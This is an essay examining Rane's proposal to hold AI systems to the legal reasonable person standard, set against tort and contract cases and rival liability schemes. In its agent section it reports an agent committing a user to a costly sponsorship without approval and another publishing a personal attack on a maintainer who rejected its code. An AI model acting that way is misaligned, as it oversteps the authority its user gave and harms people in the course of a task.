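# The Reasonable Person Standard for AI: Sunayana Rane's 2024 Position Paper and the Debate over Its Proposal

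## What the law means by a reasonable person

The reasonable person standard is a legal test that compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), Sunayana Rane proposed it as an explicit goal for AI research, arguing that developers should build and test AI systems to behave at least as well as courts expect a reasonable human to behave in the same role. Rane, the sole author, listed affiliations with Princeton's computer science department and the University of Chicago Law School. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024 and that July in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference (PMLR volume 235, pages 42127–42137).

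Rane's paper is a position paper. ICML introduced a separate track for such papers in 2024 and expected to accept about the same share of submissions as in the main track. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, the track's chair, Kiri Wagstaff (2023), wrote that reviewers would look mainly for "a compelling perspective that warrants greater exposure" among machine learning researchers. Authors had to support their position with reasoning, and with evidence where appropriate, but reviewers did not have to agree with it. Papers that described new research without advocating a position belonged in the main track. Rane reports no experiments, and the paper's acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, not that they endorsed it.

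### Negligence and the haystack

Courts apply the standard most often in tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can claim compensation. In American law, people who get hurt bear their own losses by default. The most common exception is negligence, in which someone who fails to take reasonable care is liable for the harm this causes to a person owed that care.

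*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) sets out what a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case. Suppose a shopper slips on spilled oil in a grocery store and breaks a wrist. The shopper must first show that the store owed a duty of reasonable care, which is easy because stores owe this duty to their customers. The shopper must then show that the staff breached that duty, for example by leaving the oil on the floor for forty minutes. Causation has two parts. The delay must have caused the fall, meaning that prompt mopping would have prevented it, and the injury must be closely enough connected to the carelessness for the law to count it, which lawyers call proximate cause. Finally, the shopper must have suffered actual harm. Someone who slips but isn't hurt has no negligence claim, however careless the staff were.

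Jurors use the reasonable person standard to decide whether there was a breach. They ask, for example, whether a reasonable storekeeper would have cleaned the floor sooner. If not, the store pays nothing, even though someone got hurt there. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, and negligence law does not make them pay for every injury that results. Jaeger ties the standard to duty as well, because reasonable care is what people owe one another.

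The test is harsher than it sounds in one respect, because jurors consider only the occasion that led to the injury. Every driver's mind wanders at some point in a ten-hour trip, but a driver who hits someone during their only lapse in a lifetime of careful driving can't use that record as a defense.

Law teachers usually trace the standard to an English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), although Jaeger notes that its origin is disputed and that one historian dates it to 1796. Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Hay heats up as it decomposes and can catch fire by itself. Over five weeks, people repeatedly warned Menlove that his stack was dangerous, but he said he would chance it. He built a sort of chimney into the stack, but the hay caught fire anyway, and the fire destroyed two cottages belonging to his neighbor, Vaughan.

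The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether Menlove had shown the caution of a prudent man, and they found against him. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the jurors should have asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence." The judges rejected this argument, saying that individual judgment was "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and that a test based on it would be no rule at all.

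Lawyers call this an objective standard, meaning that it does not change with the defendant's own intelligence, temperament or good intentions. The results can be cruel. In a 1996 Wisconsin case that Jaeger cites, the court held a teenage girl with cerebral palsy, who functioned at the cognitive level of a preschooler, to the same standard of care as anyone else.

Courts adjust the standard for some people. They compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and a blind person with a reasonable blind person. Professional skill raises the standard, so a doctor has to act as a reasonable doctor would. Courts generally make no adjustment for cognitive disability, and Menlove would still lose his case today.

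Ordinary people seem to imagine the reasonable person in a similar way. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave participants eleven fictional cases. One group chose which of the defendant's features a reasonable person in that situation would share, and kept 59 percent of them. A second group chose which features would differ, and changed only 6 percent. Almost all of those changes were to the defendant's actions rather than to who the defendant was. A third group rated possible standards from 0 to 100, and on average preferred a generic reasonable person (68) to one with the defendant's demographic traits (55) or personality and preferences (52).

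### Rules, standards and the Hand formula

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what people may do, such as drive no faster than 25 miles per hour. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves that to judgment in context. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, illustrate standards with a spill in a grocery store. No statute says that a store has three minutes to mop up, and how quickly it must act may depend on whether it is a crowded Saturday or a quiet Tuesday night.

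Rules are easier to follow and enforce than standards, but no one can write enough of them to cover every case. The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that rules give clearer guidance but sacrifice some justice, because they stop a judge from weighing everything relevant. Other scholars worry that standards give judges too much discretion.

The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, tried to give the standard more structure. A barge had broken loose from a pier in New York, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant aboard. Hand named three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precaution that would prevent it (B). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

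B < P × L.

Suppose a warehouse owner can install a $1,000 alarm, and without it there is a 1 percent chance of a fire that would cost the neighbors $500,000. The expected loss, P × L, is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000. The alarm costs less than that, so an owner who goes without it is negligent. Going without it would not be negligent if the chance of fire were 0.2 percent or lower, because the expected loss would then be no more than the $1,000 alarm.

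The sum is correct only if the alarm removes the whole risk. As Jaeger puts it, the formula compares the cost of the precaution with the *reduction* in expected losses. An alarm that only cut the chance of fire from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would reduce the expected loss by $500, and under the formula the owner could reasonably do without it.

The formula is more influential among scholars than in courtrooms. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) point out that the current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in judging care, but does not adopt the formula's inequality. Jury instructions rarely if ever mention the formula.

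### What people do, or what they ought to do

Hand's inequality contains no term for how other people behave. On a strictly economic reading, a defendant can be negligent for skipping a precaution that nobody takes. This reading falls on the prescriptive side of a long dispute over whether "reasonable" describes what people ordinarily do or prescribes what they ought to do.

The language of the courts supports the descriptive reading. Judges tell jurors to look for "ordinary care," and defendants can offer their compliance with community custom as evidence that they were careful. But people are often careless in the same way. If average conduct were always good enough, nobody would be liable for an accident caused by a risk that most people take. Rane's example is texting while driving, which is unreasonable even if the average driver occasionally does it. Hand made the same point in the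 *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about a tugboat, when he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In 2014 Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court went further, calling it misconceived to have actual bus passengers testify about what they would have done.

Jaeger describes an "aspirational" reasonable person who falls between the two, more careful than most people but acting only in ways that some real person would. Suppose a pedestrian slips on a banana peel that 25 percent of people would have noticed. The pedestrian was not negligent by the standard of the average person, but was negligent by the standard of someone at the 90th percentile of attentiveness, which is where Jaeger provisionally puts the aspirational person.

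In Jaeger's first experiment on how jurors understand "reasonable," 99 US residents judged negligence cases. Their verdicts depended on whether 10 or 90 percent of others would have taken the precaution, but not on whether it was worth its cost. Tobia and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have nudged people toward custom by speaking of "ordinary care," though they add that real instructions do the same. People can apply the economic reading, however. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all of them judged negligence by whether the precaution was worth its cost.

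Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested a third possibility, that the word blends the two readings. In the last of three experiments, 217 people recruited online estimated 13 quantities that could matter in a legal dispute, such as the hours of notice a landlord gives before entering or the interest rate on a loan. Each of four groups estimated either the average, ideal, reasonable or *legally* reasonable amounts. For the number of weeks a defendant waits before a criminal trial, the mean estimates were 17 for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. Eleven of the 13 legally reasonable amounts fell between the average and the ideal, as did 11 of the 13 reasonable amounts, compared with about a third expected by chance.

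When Tobia predicted the legally reasonable amounts from the average and ideal amounts, the ideal carried more weight than the average (0.65 against 0.36). For the group asked only what was "reasonable", the ideal alone predicted the answers nearly as well as both together, so the evidence for a mixture is weaker there. The averages are also participants' guesses, not court statistics, and naming a number of weeks requires less judgment than deciding whether Menlove was careless with his hay.

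The pattern has held up well outside the United States. Tobia and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,351 people in ten countries, asking about 33 quantities. In nine of the countries, the reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or matched one of them, for at least 85 percent of the quantities. In India the figure was 30 percent, no better than chance. Indian respondents also put the ideal share of schoolchildren who are bullied above the average share, which may mean that some of them misread the task. American law professors hold similar views to the public. A survey of more than 600 found that 84 percent thought custom should inform judgments of what is reasonable, 70 percent thought what is good or just should, and only 40 percent thought what is efficient should.

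A known weakness of lay judgment, however, is that jurors know the outcome. Susan and Gary LaBine asked mock jurors to assess therapists judging whether a patient was dangerous. Of the jurors told that the patient later became violent, 24 percent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6 percent of those told that no violence followed.

### Why a machine learning researcher would want such a standard

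Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers, its users or society intend. Part of that work, called value specification, is stating what the system should aim at or avoid. Developers face the same problem as lawmakers, because a system that talks with millions of people will soon run into cases that no one writing specific rules thought of, while a broad instruction such as "be helpful and avoid harm" requires some way to tell whether a particular answer complies. The reasonable person standard is also broad, but it comes with a long record of decided cases, and researchers can ask ordinary people to apply it, which is much of its appeal for Rane.

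The reasonable person standard is not hard to put into words for a machine. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to label an answer "reasonable," "neutral" or "unreasonable." The prompt describes the reasonable person as a law-abiding figure of "ordinary prudence" who is not negligent and considers other people's safety. Lawyers have long disputed whether "ordinary" prudence means the prudence most people show or the prudence they ought to show. The prompt doesn't specify which, so the model has to choose a meaning each time it picks a label.

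## Rane's argument that AI should meet the standard

Rane starts from the observation that AI systems now do work that until recently only people did. They answer customers, drive cars and help officials decide who receives state aid or how long a convicted defendant spends in prison. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems now act in areas where human conduct has set the norm.
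2. The law governs human conduct in those areas largely by asking whether it was reasonable.
3. People can recognize reasonable conduct, and keep their own conduct within its bounds, without an exact definition.
4. So AI researchers should make reasonable behavior an explicit goal when they build and test models.

Most of the paper uses court cases to support the second premise, but the third matters more, since no one can try to meet a standard that people don't recognize. As evidence for the third, Rane points out that few disputes lead to a lawsuit and fewer reach trial, which suggests that people mostly agree about what is reasonable. This evidence is weak, because people also stay out of court when suing costs too much or an insurer pays. Tobia's surveys, in which people gave orderly answers about reasonable amounts, are better evidence, though orderly averages can hide a lot of disagreement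 between individuals.

The conclusion also depends on an analogy, which Rane admits is crude, between a model's training data and the upbringing, schooling and experience that jurors bring to a case. Rane writes that models may already have what they need to learn a human sense of reasonableness, but that nobody will know until researchers test for it. This uncertainty is a good reason to do the research even if the models fail.

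Rane also separates intelligent behavior from reasonable behavior. Some people show one without the other, and Rane thinks AI research has concentrated on intelligence. Researchers usually measure how many mistakes a system makes, but Rane also wants to know what type of mistakes they are and whether a person could understand them, work around them and limit the damage. Suppose two programs transcribe doctors' notes, and each gets one word in a hundred wrong. One misspells the names of drugs, which a pharmacist will notice and correct. The other replaces them with the names of different drugs, which a pharmacist can't easily catch.

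### Contracts and the reasonable listener

Rane begins with contract law because it deals with language. A few spoken words can create a contract, and a court may later have to decide what they meant. The courts in the cases Rane discusses mostly looked at what people said rather than what they privately thought, although lawyers used to describe a contract as a "meeting of the minds."

Rane's main example is *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), a Missouri Court of Appeals case. Charles Embry's employment contract had run out on December 15. Eight days later he told the company's president that he would quit at once unless he got a contract for another year. The president answered, "Go ahead, you're all right," and told him to get his men out and not to worry. Embry stayed, and the company later fired him. The president said he had only meant to postpone the question.

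The trial court had made the outcome depend on whether both men intended a contract, and the company won. The Missouri Court of Appeals held that this was the wrong test, because the president's words were enough to create a contract whatever he privately meant. It threw out the judgment and sent the case back to the trial court, so Rane's statement that the company "was held to its promise" goes slightly too far.

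This approach suits language models. Nobody has a reliable way to read a model's intentions, and Rane doubts that "intent" has a clear meaning for a set of numerical weights. Under the rule in *Embry*, the speaker's intent doesn't matter. A researcher can show people a model's reply and ask whether they would take it as a commitment. If they reasonably would, the model has made the kind of statement that would bind a human speaker, even if its developer can show that it was a hallucination.

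*Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917) concerned a term the parties had left out of their contract. Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, had given Otis Wood, an advertising agent, the exclusive right to market her name in return for a share of the profits. She then made sales without him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that the contract was invalid because he had never promised to market anything. He had promised only to account for any money received and to file any patents needed.

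New York's highest court ruled for Wood, four to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found an implied promise to make reasonable efforts, although the document did not state one. A language model constantly has to fill in unstated terms like this. Someone who asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to Toronto also expects it to choose a date when they can travel.

Cardozo could infer the missing term because he could imagine what each party wanted from the deal. Rane worries that people can't safely make the same assumptions about text from a language model. Until they can, Rane argues, researchers have not properly aligned AI with humans at the level of words and concepts. This test is demanding, since three of the seven judges disagreed with Cardozo even though both parties were human.

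The law also protects speakers from listeners who take them too literally. In the 1990s Pepsi ran a commercial for a promotion that let customers exchange points for merchandise. It showed a T-shirt for 75 points, a leather jacket for 1,450 and finally a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at his school, with the caption "7,000,000 Pepsi Points." Customers could buy extra points for ten cents each. John Leonard raised about $700,000, mailed a check with an order form and demanded the jet, which cost roughly $23 million.

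Judge Kimba Wood ruled for Pepsi in 1999, in an opinion that the law professor Gregory Mark reproduced for a contracts class in *Pepsi & The Harrier Jet* (2024). Wood had to explain why the commercial was funny. She pointed out that the boy flew without a helmet, that no school would let a pupil park a fighter jet by the bicycle rack, and that the price was too good to be true. The Second Circuit affirmed her decision in *John D.R. Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000). The decision rested on three grounds: a reasonable viewer wouldn't have taken the commercial as a serious offer, advertisements generally aren't offers, and there was no signed written contract. Because of the last two, Leonard would probably have lost even if the commercial had been less silly.

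The case tests whether a language model can use context to interpret the commercial. Rane suspected in 2024 that many of the best models of the time would take it literally, but did not test any, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The case also shows that courts don't always let ordinary people decide what is reasonable. Leonard wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation," but Judge Wood refused and decided herself what a reasonable viewer would have thought.

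A speaker can be held to an agreement he meant as a joke. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court ordered a man to sell his farm although he said the deal had been a drunken bluff, because the buyer could reasonably have believed he was serious. The agreement in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) had two equally good readings. Two merchants had agreed on a shipment of cotton aboard the *Peerless*, but there were two ships of that name and each man said he had meant a different one, so the court declined to enforce the contract. Rane suggests that the law should perhaps make the same allowance for ambiguous text from a language model, and that researchers could help determine how clear such text has to be.

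### The airline's chatbot

The only decided chatbot case that Rane cites, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), also appears under contract law. It was a small-claims dispute before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference in fare, and Moffatt filed a claim for it.

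Rane describes the outcome as an application of the principle in *Embry*, under which the airline was bound by the chatbot's words because customers reasonably took them as true. But the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading and that relying on it was reasonable. A true and clear statement would have left Moffatt without a claim, so Rane is wrong to write that it did not matter whether the information was true.

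The tribunal assessed the airline's conduct rather than the chatbot's, finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and that Moffatt had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission." The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Rane attributes the chatbot's advice to a large language model, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

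Taking care is a defense to a negligence claim but not to a claim for breach of contract, and this difference matters for AI companies. If Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot properly and corrected errors quickly, it might have won even though Moffatt had reasonably believed the chatbot. So the case supports Rane's view that companies are responsible for what their systems tell people, but it is not an example of a court holding an AI system to the reasonable person standard.

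### Tort law and the burning rat

Rane's tort law argument starts with Menlove and his haystack. Since poor judgment was no excuse for Menlove, Rane argues, a record of erratic behavior is no excuse for an AI system or the people responsible for it. A company can't defend itself by pointing out that everyone knows language models are unpredictable. If anything, that known unpredictability makes the company's position worse, because people are liable for harm they could have foreseen.

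Rane uses *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case, to answer a defense an AI company might raise, that nobody could have predicted the particular thing its system did. William Daniels, a minor, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room where a gas heater was burning. According to the account given at trial, a rat hiding in the machine ran out soaked in gasoline, caught fire at the heater and fled back to the machine, which exploded. Daniels died, and his family sued his employer.

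The employer argued that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat, but the state's supreme court upheld the verdict against it. Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* quotes the court's explanation that the negligence lay in "the juxtaposition of the gasolene and the open flame." The employer had to foresee the kind of accident that happened, not the exact chain of events that set off the explosion.

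The case also offers a lesson about enforcing safety rules, which Rane does not draw. The employer's witnesses testified that it had repeatedly told workers not to use gasoline. The court treated this as evidence that the employer expected them to use it, and held that an employer must enforce its safety rules as well as adopt them. *The Flaming Rat Case*, a post on the law blog Abnormal Use, goes further and attributes the whole decision to the employer's failure to warn Daniels and enforce its own rule. On that reading, a developer that forbids a dangerous use in its terms of service, knows that customers ignore the ban and does nothing about it is in much the same position as Daniels's employer.

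Rane concludes that erratic behavior is itself a foreseeable risk of AI, so anyone who deploys it should take reasonable precautions or not deploy it. This conclusion is too broad as it stands. The Mississippi court named a specific danger, an explosion from gasoline near a flame. If the danger is only that a model might do something strange, almost any harm counts as foreseeable. Rane partly recognizes the problem and asks researchers to help work out which AI risks people should be able to foresee.

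When an AI system is a product, its maker may also be liable for a design defect, a flaw in the design that causes injury. Rane describes two tests that American courts use, often together:

- Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- Under the reasonable alternative design test, it is defective if the maker could have used a reasonable safer design and didn't.

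Rane's example for the first test is a pair of lawyers whom a Manhattan judge fined for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Even people with legal training had expected something different from the product. For the second test, Rane mentions algorithms audited for racial and gender bias. A company that chooses an unaudited algorithm when an audited one is available will get little sympathy. Rane thinks most AI makers will find the second test easier to pass.

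A test based on consumer expectations fits Rane's interest in types of mistakes, because users may tolerate many ordinary errors but not a single bizarre one. But expectations change, and as more people learn that chatbots invent sources, ordinary consumers may come to expect it. The test would then become easier to pass even if the product hadn't improved. That conflicts with the lesson Rane takes from Menlove, that a bad record doesn't lower the standard.

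### Doubt, intent and police algorithms

A criminal jury may convict only if the evidence proves guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt." Rane uses the Nevada Supreme Court's *McCullough v. State* (1983) to show how courts have resisted putting a number on that standard. During jury selection, the trial judge had described the burden of proof on a scale from zero to ten. The judge said that civil cases needed a little over five and that reasonable doubt was about "seven and a half, if you had to put it on a scale." The jury convicted McCullough.

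The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction and called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative." Jurors might have thought that a 75 percent chance of guilt was enough. Rane takes the ruling as a warning to researchers who want to reduce reasonableness to a score, but it is narrower than that. It concerned what judges may tell jurors, not whether researchers may measure what jurors think. A Nevada statute barred judges from giving jurors any definition of reasonable doubt except the statute's own, and the court objected to the numbers particularly because the judge had also given a faulty written instruction.

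Counting how often a word is used in a particular sense doesn't settle what it means either. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered whether someone who has a gun in their car "carries" it. The majority said yes, partly because a search of newspapers found that about a third of uses of "carry" referred to carrying something other than on one's person. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the other two-thirds must then support the opposite reading. Rane asks whether a reading could be reasonable if only one person in a hundred would adopt it, and whether AI should face a stricter test, but answers neither question.

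Intent is a harder problem in criminal law than in contract law. A criminal court often has to decide whether someone acted on purpose, recklessly or carelessly, and may punish people more severely if they deliberately avoided learning the truth. Rane doesn't know what these distinctions would mean for a model. It is also unclear whose state of mind should count when a person hands a controversial decision to an AI system to escape blame.

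Rane's strongest demands concern the police. Courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without hindsight. Some police forces also use commercial algorithms that score people on how likely they are to commit a crime, by methods the public can't inspect. Rane argues that these systems should meet at least the limits that apply to human officers, and ideally many more. Rane would also apply the reasonable person standard to the decision to use such an algorithm, and wants the people it scores to be able to understand it.

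### What Rane concedes

Rane wants an AI system to behave like a reasonable person when it deals with people or influences decisions about them, for example when it helps a nurse diagnose sepsis. Rane would not apply the standard to programs that play Go or predict how proteins fold, as long as they stay within those tasks, because they are useful for finding solutions that people wouldn't.

What people consider reasonable can also be wrong. Rane notes that a century or two ago, people would have considered it unreasonable for a woman to practice law. Courts can correct such views over time because the parties to a case argue over what is reasonable. People would need the same opportunity to challenge AI decisions, so Rane wants explanations that a layperson can follow. Rane thinks much existing work on interpreting models falls well short of this.

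Rane's last concession is about differences between places. Conservationists use AI to search drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American lab may not distinguish these farmers from poachers. Rane recommends involving local communities early and questions whether an AI system should make this judgment at all.

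Rane calls for qualitative study of how particular models behave, based on data from both people and models and drawing on cognitive and social science. Rane thinks even small steps would be useful. But the paper proposes no benchmark or training method. A developer who wants to train a model to be more reasonable needs at least some way to rank its answers, and Rane doesn't explain how to get one.

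### One word, several tests

A more basic difficulty is that "reasonable" applies to different things in these cases. In negligence it describes the care someone took. In *Embry* it describes how a listener understood a remark, and even a careful speaker could be bound by that understanding. In a criminal trial it describes a doubt. In *Moffatt* it describes both the airline's care and the customer's reliance. A language model could work out what people mean very well and still act carelessly when it controls a bank account, so passing one kind of test would not show that it meets the other standards.

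Rane's best reply is that all these uses draw on the same shared sense of how people behave, which she describes as common sense and good faith. This has some merit, since foreseeing that a customer will read a sentence as a promise, or that a worker will ignore a safety rule, requires predicting what other people will do. Rane also discusses the areas of law separately and asks researchers to study reasonable behavior in different contexts, so the proposal doesn't require a single test. Researchers can measure whether a model that does well in one area also does well in another. Until they have, a developer who shows that a chatbot interprets contracts sensibly hasn't shown that it behaves reasonably in other areas.

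## Whom to judge and what to compare an AI with

Rane measures an AI system against a person. Other scholars and some lawmakers would measure it against something else, or judge the company behind it instead of the system's conduct.

### Comparing safety records

*Reasonable AI* (2023), by University of Iowa law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposed a different comparison group eight months before Rane's paper appeared. Diamantis argues that negligence law has no obvious group to compare an AI with. Reasonable humans are too low a standard, Diamantis argues, because AI can and should outperform them on many tasks, and there are often too few other AIs to give a meaningful baseline. Diamantis would therefore combine the two groups and treat an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the pooled injury rate for all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct.

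Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose humans drive 900 million miles a year and have 3 injury crashes per million miles, while AIs drive 100 million miles and have 1 per million. The combined rate is

(900 × 3 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 2.8

injury crashes per million miles. A new system with a rate of 2.0 passes, and its maker owes nothing for the crashes it causes. That includes a crash in which the system malfunctions and kills someone, as Diamantis confirmed in an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*. Now swap the mileage, so that AIs drive 900 million miles and humans 100 million:

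(100 × 3 + 900 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.2.

The same system now fails, although neither it nor anyone else drives any differently.

Diamantis counts this as an advantage because the standard for AI becomes stricter as algorithms improve. Another claimed advantage is that firms would have an incentive to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall," but the invented numbers don't fully support this. After the swap, a system with a rate of 2.0 would still prevent one injury crash for every million miles it took over from human drivers, yet its maker would be liable.

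The test can also be too lenient. If the AIs in the first example had 5 injury crashes per million miles instead of 1, the combined rate would be 3.2. A new system at 3.1 would then pass despite being more dangerous than the average human driver. Courts could prevent this by capping the threshold at the human rate.

The proposal works best where someone already counts accidents, as states do for cars. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives a teenager bad advice, because nobody records how often friends, teachers and websites do the same. It also isn't clear whether to count conversations, users or hours. And a count of injuries omits their severity and the cost of preventing them, both of which the Hand formula includes.

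### Judging the people behind the program

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from a different problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many laws make liability depend on intent, and today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. A company might therefore escape liability by giving a program work where a human employee's intent could have made the company liable.

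Ayres and Balkin suggest that the law could either treat a program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard regardless of intent. Either way, the people and companies are responsible, because the program is only a technology they use.

They also explain why AI should not get the leniency the law sometimes gives people. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If this test were easier to meet, people might be afraid to say valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

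Suppose someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents several. The law expects a journalist to check sources before publishing, but Ayres and Balkin reject comparing the model to a journalist because it works by predicting text. They compare the model to a badly designed product. A court would consider whether the designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and kept it up to date. A user who publishes the invented crimes has a separate duty to check them.

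Rane would begin with what a reasonable person in the same role would have done, so a court would look at different evidence under each approach. But Ayres and Balkin also keep human standards, arguing that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent." A firm that lets an AI manage its clients' money would owe them the same high level of care that a human manager does. Their approach makes clear who has to pay, but courts would still have to work out how much testing a reasonable designer would do.

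### A checklist for AI agents

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) offers a more specific answer for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay for the sponsorship, and after the organizers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

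Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard," a developer has taken reasonable care if the system has four features:

- **Confirmation.** Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, costly or legally binding, the agent describes its plan and waits for approval.
- **Transparency.** When someone may rely on a recommendation, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Grounding.** During a long task, the agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
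- **Logging.** The developer or operator keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

Yao wants courts to check for features because most judges and juries lack the expertise to decide whether an AI's output was reasonable. An expert can inspect the code and logs to establish whether a confirmation step exists. This approach would move the law partway from a standard toward a rule, and it would have covered the Davos case well.

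It is hard to decide when the confirmation step should apply. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before technically risky operations, but that the legal question is whether they also stop before promising money or publishing an accusation. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. To stop before publishing something like that, an agent has to recognize that a blog post could damage someone's reputation. This takes some of the judgment about people that Rane wants researchers to test for, so the checklist doesn't replace that judgment.

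Yao also concedes that the features need testing, since users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them. So a developer could include all four features and still sell an agent that people can't use safely.

### Liability without carelessness

A company can take every reasonable precaution and its AI may still hurt someone. Under negligence law, the victim then bears the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that AI agents pose to others.

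Strict liability makes a company liable for harm without proof that anyone was careless. It would shift the remaining loss to the company, which profits from the system and can spread the cost across its customers. Jurors would no longer have to find the careless decision among thousands of design choices. A company that has to pay for every injury also has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, even if no jury would think of it.

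A New Jersey bill, A5607, would apply this approach to chatbots. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user," as Lauren Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. They could be liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot. They would also have to assess their chatbots for risks every month, according to the bill's official statement, which Max Pizarro (2026) reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*.

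The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on October 5, 2026, and the Assembly's public safety committee advanced it on October 19 by a vote of 5–1–1. On November 17 it was still before the Appropriations Committee, according to Giella. Pizarro quotes the committee's chair, Joe Danielsen, who is also a sponsor, describing the bill as ensuring that providers were "taking care not to cause injury." That sounds more like negligence than strict liability. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, does make care relevant. It would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but reasonable efforts would be a defense.

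A5607 follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with two other advocacy groups. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) has similar wording and would make a provider liable for injuries "regardless of whether the chatbot provider exercised all reasonable care." The Illinois House sent HB5044 back to its Rules Committee in March 2026. The trade association NetChoice (2026) testified against the bill, arguing that AI systems are not products and that the state's fraud and negligence laws are enough.

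Supporters of strict liability need to answer the objection that it could discourage providers from offering useful help. Suppose a chatbot helps a hundred people through a crisis and makes things worse for one. Its provider would have to pay for that harm and would gain nothing for helping the hundred, so it might stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all. Diamantis makes the broader objection that strict corporate liability dampens innovation.

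Strict liability would also leave some difficult questions for trial. The victim would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Product liability also usually requires a defect. The official statement for A5607 mentions injury but not defects, so courts might have to decide whether the bill drops that requirement.

Yao would apply strict liability when an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, but fault would still matter when the person and agent were pursuing the same plan. If the company's logs were missing or incomplete, the court could hold that against the company.

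### One act or the whole record

Suppose a company's driverless cars have 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. One of the cars reaches a freeway closed for construction and tries to get around the patrol cars holding back traffic, but nobody gets hurt.

The car that tries to pass the patrol cars does badly on Rane's test, because a reasonable driver wouldn't do that. A good record doesn't excuse it, just as Menlove couldn't have defended himself by pointing to his other haystacks that never caught fire. The car's mistake is also the type that concerns Rane most, because people nearby wouldn't expect it and might not be able to protect themselves.

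The company does well on Diamantis's test. If humans have 3 injury crashes per million miles, as in the earlier example, the company's cars have 0.6, which is below both combined rates. The freeway episode wouldn't count against the company, since nobody was hurt.

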